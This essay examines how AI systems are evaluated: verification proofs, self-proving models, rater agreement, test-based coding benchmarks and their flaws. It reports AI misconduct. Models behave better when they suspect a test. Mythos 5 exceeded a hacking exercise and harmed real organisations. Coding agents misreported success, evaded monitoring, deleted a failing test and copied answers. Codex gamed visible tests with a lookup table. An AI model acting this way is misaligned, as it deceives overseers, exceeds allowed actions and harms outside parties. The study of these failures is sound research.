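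Every extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units may have up to 2^300 of them, roughly 10^90. Verification tools save work by ruling out most cases in large groups. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues used such a tool on prototype networks of that size for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on avoiding collisions. They proved that the networks they checked never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, for stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. They also found a counterexample to another property.

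Proofs like these need no assumption about how often each input occurs, and an adversary searching within the stated range will find no input that violates the guarantee. The guarantee does not apply outside that range, and it covers the network but not the radar that feeds it. Galois says that most of the methods proposed so far work only on relatively small trained models. Size may become less of a barrier as computers and AI provers improve, but people will still have to specify what they want proved.

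### Why "safe" is hard to specify

The ACAS Xu property was easy to write down because distance, angle and speed are numbers. Galois considers a network that processes images from a car's camera. The network should never mistake a stop sign for a tree, but it receives a grid of pixel values, and nobody can say exactly which grids show a stop sign. With such a definition, the car would hardly need a neural network. Galois says more generally that machine learning does best precisely where people lack a good definition of what is going on.

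Researchers often prove a narrower property. They take one photograph that a person has labelled "stop sign" and prove that no change of up to, say, 2% in each pixel alters the network's answer. This proof is exact and useful, but it covers only images very close to that photograph and relies on a person for the label. A photograph of a stop sign covered in snow, or taken from an odd angle, has very different pixel values, so the proof doesn't cover it.

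Writing a specification is harder still for a chatbot. To specify the requirement "never give instructions for making a nerve agent", someone would have to define the set of texts that count as instructions, including those that are partial, written in Hungarian, or disguised as a short story. Other requirements depend on facts outside the text. A nurse and someone who is suicidal may both type the same question about the maximum dose of a common painkiller. The answer is helpful to the nurse and may be dangerous for the other person, but a specification in terms of inputs and outputs would have to treat them alike.

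A developer can replace the requirement that a system never give dangerous instructions with an exact one, such as "the output never contains any phrase on this list", and can prove that a simple filter enforces it. But the list is only a proxy, and a paraphrase gets past it. A system that refuses every request also provably never gives dangerous instructions, so the developer would need to specify "helpful" as well. That is just as hard to make exact, because what helps depends on what the person was trying to do, and she may have explained it badly or not have decided yet.

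### Models that prove their own answers

Another approach is to require a proof with every answer, rather than prove anything about the model itself. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum developed this idea in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They fix a verifier V in advance and train a model to produce an answer and then prove to V that it is correct. V must be *sound*, which means that it almost never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the input and whatever strategy the model uses.

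The experiments used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 is 2, and supplies the numbers −9 and 47 as proof. V checks that 2 divides both 240 and 46, and that −9 × 240 + 47 × 46 = 2. These checks are enough because any number that divides both 240 and 46 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore divides 2, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. The researchers trained a small language model to do this in two ways, by having it imitate examples of proofs that V accepts and by having it learn by trial and error from V's verdicts. The model produced valid proofs less often than right answers, but did much better when the examples included the intermediate steps.

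A proof can also be a conversation in which V questions the model. This makes it possible to prove some claims that have no obvious short certificate. Suppose the model claims that two diagrams of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. V secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the model which one it was. If the diagrams do differ, a capable enough model can always tell. If one can be relabelled to match the other, the model can only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such conversations can in principle settle every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. They can prove, for example, that the dean's list allows no acceptable group of a hundred students. However, the side giving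 the proof may need an impractical amount of computation.

The guarantee covers each accepted answer separately, so almost nothing that undermines the rule of three affects it. It holds even if the inputs are strange, the user is hostile or the developer replaced the model overnight, because it depends only on V. The model's reliability affects only how often users get no proved answer, and that rate must again be estimated by sampling.

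The method is limited to tasks for which someone can define a correct answer exactly and build a V that recognises it, such as arithmetic, scheduling, theorem proving in Lean and writing programs to a formal specification. Diagnosis doesn't qualify, because whether a patient has the disease depends on her body and not only on the text that describes her. Essay writing doesn't qualify either, because V would need a definition of quality, which the two teachers never had.

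### When the model recognises the test

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is valid whether or not anyone is checking it, but a language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This undermines the assumption that trials resemble real use, and better sampling of questions may not fix the problem. Researchers call recognising or even suspecting a test *evaluation awareness*. A model may mention this awareness in its written reasoning, or it may show only in the model's internal activity.

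Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of a benchmark that measures how well models find obscure information on the web. In some runs, the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Those answers were correct, but they were not evidence that the model could have found the information by searching.

The effect on tests of good behaviour is harder to see. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains how Anthropic looked for it in Claude Mythos 5.2. The company ran automated audits of the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity then went through each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the model's suspicion that it was being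 tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

AISI also tested the model. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is mainly about whether overseers can still catch an AI agent that misbehaves. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One finding concerns evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

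The 96% and the 43% measure different things. AISI's figure counts every run of one test in which the model considered that it might be being tested, even if it then dismissed the idea. Anthropic's figure covers a range of audits and counts only the cases where the suspicion seemed to influence a choice. Neither figure shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or less careful because nothing seems to be at stake.

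The rule of three shows roughly how much evidence a tester could lose when a model suspects a test. Suppose a model completes 30,000 trials without a failure, but suspects a test in 96% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1,200 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it suspects a test in 43% of trials, the bound is about 1 in 5,700. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that suspicion suppresses every failure and treats any thought of a test as a firm belief. The bound applies to real use if models rarely suspect a test there, and some evidence suggests that they rarely do. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, reports research on earlier Claude models that used a tool to translate internal activity into words. The tool revealed unspoken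 suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use.

A more direct way to measure the effect is to run the same task twice and change only what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, which peralice picked because it looked the most telling, and peralice calls them very tentative. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, but Fable 5.2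 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. If the results hold up, part of Fable 5.2's better score may come from recognising traps.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse, and the suspicion can be mistaken. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with a connection to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of the 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm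 real people. Its belief that it was in a test may therefore have been more an excuse than a cause. The researchers advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

That advice seems right, and it means that suspicion affects good and bad results differently. If a model misbehaves while suspecting a test, the tester still learns that it can misbehave, and that it might do so in real use if it mistakenly suspects a test. If it behaves well while suspecting a test, she learns less than she hoped. Anthropic instructs Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and if testers could establish that it does, awareness would no longer matter. For now, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company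 believes.

Records of real use avoid much of the problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it had failed to convert. A tester who ran 100 independent sessions would have a 13% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 2% of them, even if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real use. But these records become available only after people have started using the agents, and someone still has to decide which of the agents' summaries are serious misrepresentations.

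## How well do human judges of quality agree?

Suppose two examiners watch the same 100 candidates. They both pass 70, both fail 10 and disagree about the other 20, so they agree on 80% of candidates. Because both examiners pass most people, they would often agree even if they ignored the candidates' performance. If the 20 disagreements fall evenly, each examiner passes 80 people. If each had instead picked 80 people at random, both would pass a given candidate with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail that candidate with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree on about 68% of candidates by chance.

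*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the two examiners, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, so the examiners' agreement is three-eighths of the way from chance to perfect.

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If the examiners had both passed 40 and both failed 40, and had again split evenly on the other 20, their raw agreement would still be 80%, but the expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. Comparing kappas from groups with very different pass rates is therefore risky. For marks on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, or a correlation, which measures how closely two judges' marks rise and fall together.

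### Essays and conference papers

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), a study for the Educational Testing Service, Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five.

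Those figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because with 53 readers a handful of eccentric grades is enough to fill most of the scale. The median correlation between pairs of readers is a better measure, and it was only 0.31, which means that one reader's grades account for about a tenth of the variation in another's. The researchers deliberately gave the readers no common standard, since they wanted to find out why people disagree when nobody controls the grading. Exam boards that train their markers should get closer agreement.

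NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how well its reviewers, who belong to the same field, agree. In 2014 its programme chairs sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they split on 43, or 26%. The resulting kappa was 0.33.

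The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment. They describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* This time the committees did not know that any paper had a duplicate. They split on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, whereas accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced splits on 35.1%. Kappa was just under 0.35, so reviewing had become neither much better nor much worse. (The 882 include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them the committees split on about 27%.)

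In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. This is consistent with their agreement on 77% of papers, because the committees rejected most submissions and mostly agreed about which ones. Some disagreements were over papers that could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements where the person responsible had marked the decision as one that could change, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%.

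Agreement was lowest for the top papers. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, barely more than expected by chance. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Unanimity among three or four people is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem to them.

### Experts judging AI

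Many tests of AI systems now use tasks that have no answer key, so they depend on the same sort of judgement. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work by AI models and by people, and each comparison took more than an hour. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, score two graders' agreement as 100% if they reach the same verdict, 50% if only one calls a tie, and 0% if they prefer opposite pieces. The experts averaged 70.8%. Graders would average 50% by tossing a coin and 56% by picking at random among the three verdicts.

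Physicians agreed no better in HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, when they judged whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35%. Kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, close to that of the two imaginary examiners. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians had a kappa of 0.51 on 911 items.

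In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers to questions that doctors had really asked. The answers came from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, and three general-purpose models. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time. The weighted kappas were between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities they rated, including accuracy, and 0.09 for the fifth, how easily a reader could verify the answer. Feng and colleagues describe most of these values as "moderate to high", which is generous because, under a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair".

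Experts agree far more when the criteria leave little to judge. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts checked things like whether a computed value was within tolerance or a required field was present, and any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. Training helps less when the criteria are vague. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had experts rate conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects, and their agreement (kappa) was still only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

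Because experts are slow and expensive, researchers often use an AI judge and report how well it agrees with people. The table compares GDPval and *MKA* with three other evaluations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had people label undesirable behaviour by chatbots. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared marks for answers to business cases. *MeditronFO* (2026) reused HealthBench's physician verdicts and measured agreement using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.

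| Evaluation | Measure of agreement | Two people | A person and an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Same verdict | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Kappa | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Same preference, half credit for one tie | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Marks within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |
| *MeditronFO* | Macro F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |

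In each row, the AI judge agrees with people nearly as well as people agree with each other, or slightly better. Agreement varies mostly between rows, so the task seems to matter more than whether the judge is human. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) supports this within a single study. Both human raters and an AI judge agreed best on an image task, where participants had a target to match, and less well on two open-ended tasks.

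An AI judge can often agree with experts without being as good as they are. In one study covered by the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), an AI judge matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority in only 51%. Comparing an AI judge with an average of experts can also mislead. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out that averaging two experts removes some of their individual quirks, so a judge may agree with the average better than the experts agree with each other without being a better judge than either.

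Judges can also agree on individual items but differ in the overall result. The AI judge in the business study gave marks 6.4 points higher on average than people did. In the study by Feng and colleagues, AI judges generally picked the same best tool as the physicians but ranked the others quite differently. Even when the researchers pooled three AI judges, the average correlation between the pooled ranking and the physicians' was about −0.07.

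### Noise, values and shared bias

Some disagreement is random noise, as when a teacher gives an essay a lower mark than her colleague does because she is tired, and would have marked it differently the next morning. The teachers who gave 64 and 70 differed in their values, because they disagreed about how much credit originality deserves. Teachers may also share a bias, such as a preference for fluent prose, which raises the marks they all give and so causes no disagreement.

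Averaging several judges' marks is an effective way to reduce noise. If noise typically moves one teacher's mark by 6 points, it moves the average of nine teachers' marks by only 2, because the error in an average of independent marks shrinks with the square root of the number of judges. By a standard formula, if single readers correlate at r, the averages of two panels of k readers correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.31, as in the 1961 study, two panels of ten would correlate at 0.82, so a college could get quite consistent grades by averaging the marks of readers who individually agree very little.

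Averaging grades hides a difference in values instead of resolving it. Suppose half the teachers give a bold but thinly supported essay 80 and the other half give it 50. Its average is 65, the same as a dull essay that every teacher gives 65. A student who sees only the average can't tell the two cases apart. Diederich and colleagues found that most of the systematic differences between their readers came from five "schools of thought" about good writing. A panel with a different mix of schools would produce different grades, which could be just as consistent.

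Giving judges the same work twice is the surest way to tell noise from differences in values. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a breast biopsy study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists who looked again at a borderline type of case repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The HealthBench physicians never saw the same case twice, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement is noise and how much is settled difference of opinion.

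Researchers can more easily measure whether some judges are harsher than others. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model in which a reviewer's score is the sum of the quality all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively. Correcting for leniency removes only the 0.24. About half of the remaining variance is opinion that other reviewers don't share, which may include both noise and real differences about what makes research valuable. Leniency mattered even less in HealthBench, where the identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

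Some disagreement comes from unclear questions. HealthBench physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous in a way that more context could have fixed. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. This is encouraging because benchmark designers can add missing information much more easily than they can settle a medical controversy. But the distinction explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better questions probably wouldn't remove most of it.

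Averaging judges' scores doesn't remove a bias they all share, and measuring their agreement doesn't reveal it. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers by counting the references, which would agree perfectly. Real judges may share weaker biases. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and two clinicians decided whether answers to medical questions showed appropriate uncertainty. All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on the same 50 items. That clinician may have been too strict, but adding a fifth AI judge of the same kind would not show whether this was so.

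Finding a shared bias takes evidence from outside the panel. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 papers. Reviewers' scores did not predict citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Citations are a flawed proxy for quality, but the result suggests that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at choosing among good ones.

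### Comparing two at a time

Instead of asking for marks, testers often show judges two pieces of work and ask which is better. A harsh judge and a lenient one can agree on that even if they would never give the same mark. To turn the results into a ranking, statisticians commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and assumes that

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b),

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

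In Feng and colleagues' comparisons for accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer to GPT-5.5's 45.0% of the time, preferred GPT-5.5's 14.7% of the time, and called the rest ties. Ignoring ties, OpenEvidence won 45.0 / 59.7, or about 75%, which corresponds to strengths of 3 and 1. Suppose GPT-5.5 has twice the strength of some older model. OpenEvidence then has six times the older model's strength and should beat it in 6/7 of decided comparisons, or about 86%, even if nobody has compared the two.

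Chess Elo ratings use the same model. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, and a ratio of 3 is a lead of about 190 points. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses Elo ratings for its own version of GDPval. It sets the work of human experts at roughly 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, so a model rated 1,200 should win about 76% of its comparisons with experts.

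The predictions depend only on the ratios between competitors' strengths, so a ranking can't show whether even the best competitor is good enough to use. Artificial Analysis's human baseline helps, but a system can beat the average expert in most comparisons and still occasionally make a mistake that no expert would make.

The Bradley–Terry model also represents each competitor's strength with a single number, which may not be enough when judges have different values. Suppose a third of judges rank three essays A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The model gives all three essays equal strength, so it predicts an even split for every pair instead of two to one.

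A benchmark that drops ties can look much more reliable than one that keeps them. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which people comparing chatbots agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as a verdict and 81% when they did not.

Length and presentation also affect which answer wins. Each of the four systems that Feng and colleagues tested won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5, which came last, had the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence, which had sent out the surveys, came first, though its answers were about as long as those of the other two systems. A longer answer may be more useful to a doctor, but there is no obvious reason for it to be more accurate.

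The experts in GDPval saw slides and spreadsheets as well as text, and The Decoder (2025) notes that neat formatting could sway them even when the content was no better. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work, including the layout. Some of that gain is legitimate, because a client can reasonably object to a slide with overlapping text. The experts were also not fully blinded, because Grok's answers sometimes included its name.

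Testers can correct for length by estimating how much it sways judges and subtracting the effect. HealthBench Professional, a version of the benchmark built on clinicians' queries, reports a length-adjusted score (*InclusionMed*, 2026). The correction itself requires judgement, since it penalises better answers if they tend to be longer because they cover more.

### When no court could confirm the judgement

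An employer and an assistant may both know that the assistant did excellent work this year, but neither could prove it in court. Economists who study pay that depends on such judgements call this performance observable but not verifiable. A court can enforce a contract that pays per unit sold, because it can count the units. To enforce a bonus for "excellent work", it would have to judge the work again while knowing less than either side, perhaps with expert witnesses who agree with each other no more often than the GDPval graders did.

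In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy model an employer that promises a bonus for good work. At the end of the year the employer can save money by denying that the work was good, but the worker will then never believe such a promise again. The employer therefore keeps its word only if the worker's trust is worth more to it than the bonus.

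Suppose trust brings the employer an extra £2,000 a year, because the worker puts effort into things that no contract could specify. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth £2,000 / 0.10 = £20,000 today, so the worker should not believe any promise of a bonus above that. If the firm might soon close, it should discount the future at a higher rate. At 25%, the limit falls to £8,000, and the worker has less reason to make an effort.

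An objective measure, such as units sold, can help by letting the employer rely less on promises, but Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show that it can also do harm. An employer who breaks a promise loses the worker's trust, but if the measure is fairly good, the employer can pay by the measure instead and so loses less. If trust is then worth only £500 a year to the employer, the largest bonus it can credibly promise at a 10% interest rate is £5,000. A slightly better objective measure can therefore make a subjective bonus impossible and leave both sides worse off.

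In the model, the employer and worker see the same performance. The studies of essays, papers and medical answers suggest that in practice they often won't. A worker who gets a poor rating then can't tell whether the employer is cheating or honestly disagrees, and may lose trust in an honest employer. An employer can avoid these disputes by rating nearly everyone as good, but then the bonus depends little on the work. Both sides may prefer to base the bonus on something they can count, even if it captures less of what the employer wants.

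## What is lost when an automatic test stands in for a judgement of quality?

Software makes it easy to see what a countable measure misses, because people can run automatic tests on a piece of code and also show it to a reviewer. An automatic test is a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so nobody has to read the code. For example, a test of a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3.

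In an open-source project, a programmer called a *maintainer* reviews proposed changes and decides which go into the shared code. Someone reports a problem, called an issue, and someone proposes a change to the code, called a patch. The maintainer reads the patch and either merges it or asks for changes. She wants it to fix the problem, but she also has to look after the code later, so she considers whether other people will be able to read and alter it in five years.

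SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 Python projects, relies on tests alone. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each issue comes with the tests from the patch that originally fixed it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others already pass and should still pass afterwards. A model receives the issue and the old code but not the tests, and succeeds if its patch passes every test.

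### What maintainers made of patches that passed

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of these issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. All had passed the tests except a small batch that METR used as a check. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who or what had written the patches.

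METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they didn't think the rejected ones were hopeless. Some of these rejections probably reflect ordinary disagreement between competent judges, and some may reflect standards that have changed since the projects merged the patches.

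To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34% / 68% = 50%. This treats the human rate as the highest that any set of patches could reach under this review. The calculation is exact if maintainers reject the same share of good patches whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted one bad patch in ten, only about 41% of the model's patches would be good. The 68% is based on 47 patches, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score between 62% and 42%. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty.

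Even after the adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. It also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because few of the tasks are very short or very long, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

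The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests would catch more of the patches that don't fix the issue, but no test of what a program does can detect bad style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. GPT-5 wrote noticeably lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

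METR found weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time.

The study does not show that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they would normally have. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

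METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, a much smaller study, gave the first sign of the gap. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches. Only four had passed the tests, and none of the 15 was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The original maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do a task from scratch, so a passing patch could still have saved time. Maintainers in the March study were told to ignore missing tests, which may be one reason its result was less bleak.

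### Good patches that fail

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. When it checked this on 27 issues, it found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI got a very different result in February 2026, when it audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description.

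One of those problems concerns a program that draws diagrams of code. The task is to make it take account of type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name from the original author's solution that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name will fail. In another problem, the description covers one bug but the tests check the fixes for three.

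The two findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests should be concentrated there because the model had already solved most of the problems with sound tests. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be bad for some other reason. Still, METR's 27 issues were a small, non-random sample, so its assumption is probably a little too favourable to the tests.

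OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because some of the solutions had appeared in models' training data, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the second found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has retracted its recommendation.

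Most of the faults were of four kinds:

- Some tests were too strict and demanded details of the implementation that the instructions didn't mention.
- Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced.
- Some tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.
- Some instructions were misleading, because they pointed to the wrong behaviour or contradicted the tests.

Tests that cover too little are the only fault that makes a benchmark easier to pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The other faults mostly cause tests to reject good work, so a score can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because they affect different tasks and different models. The true share of broken tasks may also be higher than 30%, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks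 that the filter passed.

A model that scores 80.3% fails fewer than a fifth of the tasks, yet by either count more than a fifth have a fault other than low coverage. The model must therefore have passed some tasks that a competent programmer could fail without making a mistake. It could have guessed what the tests required or already seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

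These faults resemble the errors in formal statements that worry users of Lean, but a benchmark contains hundreds of sets of tests that must be right, and programmers wrote them for a different purpose. The programmer who wrote `get_annotation` wanted to check her own patch and had no reason to make the tests fair to other people's patches.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Passing tests is a *proxy* for good code, something easy to measure that stands in for the quality people care about. An imperfect proxy can still be useful. The number of lines a programmer writes, for instance, gives some indication of how much work she has done, unless she is paid by the line and so has a reason to write long, repetitive code. This is *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how they are assessed start to work for the measure instead of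 its purpose. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, applies the law to the oversight of AI and gives the example of programmers' pay.

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report a blatant case in *SpecBench*. They asked coding agents to build 30 large programs, gave them a set of tests to work with and kept a second set hidden. The hidden tests combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time, but added no new requirements.

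One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code written in the language C into instructions a computer can run. The agent Codex took the visible test programs, ran them through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

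Codex had also written a real compiler of 7,900 lines earlier in the same run. That version passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, so it was far more useful for compiling new programs. But the search procedure that managed the run kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, which was the table. A person who read both programs would have seen the difference in minutes.

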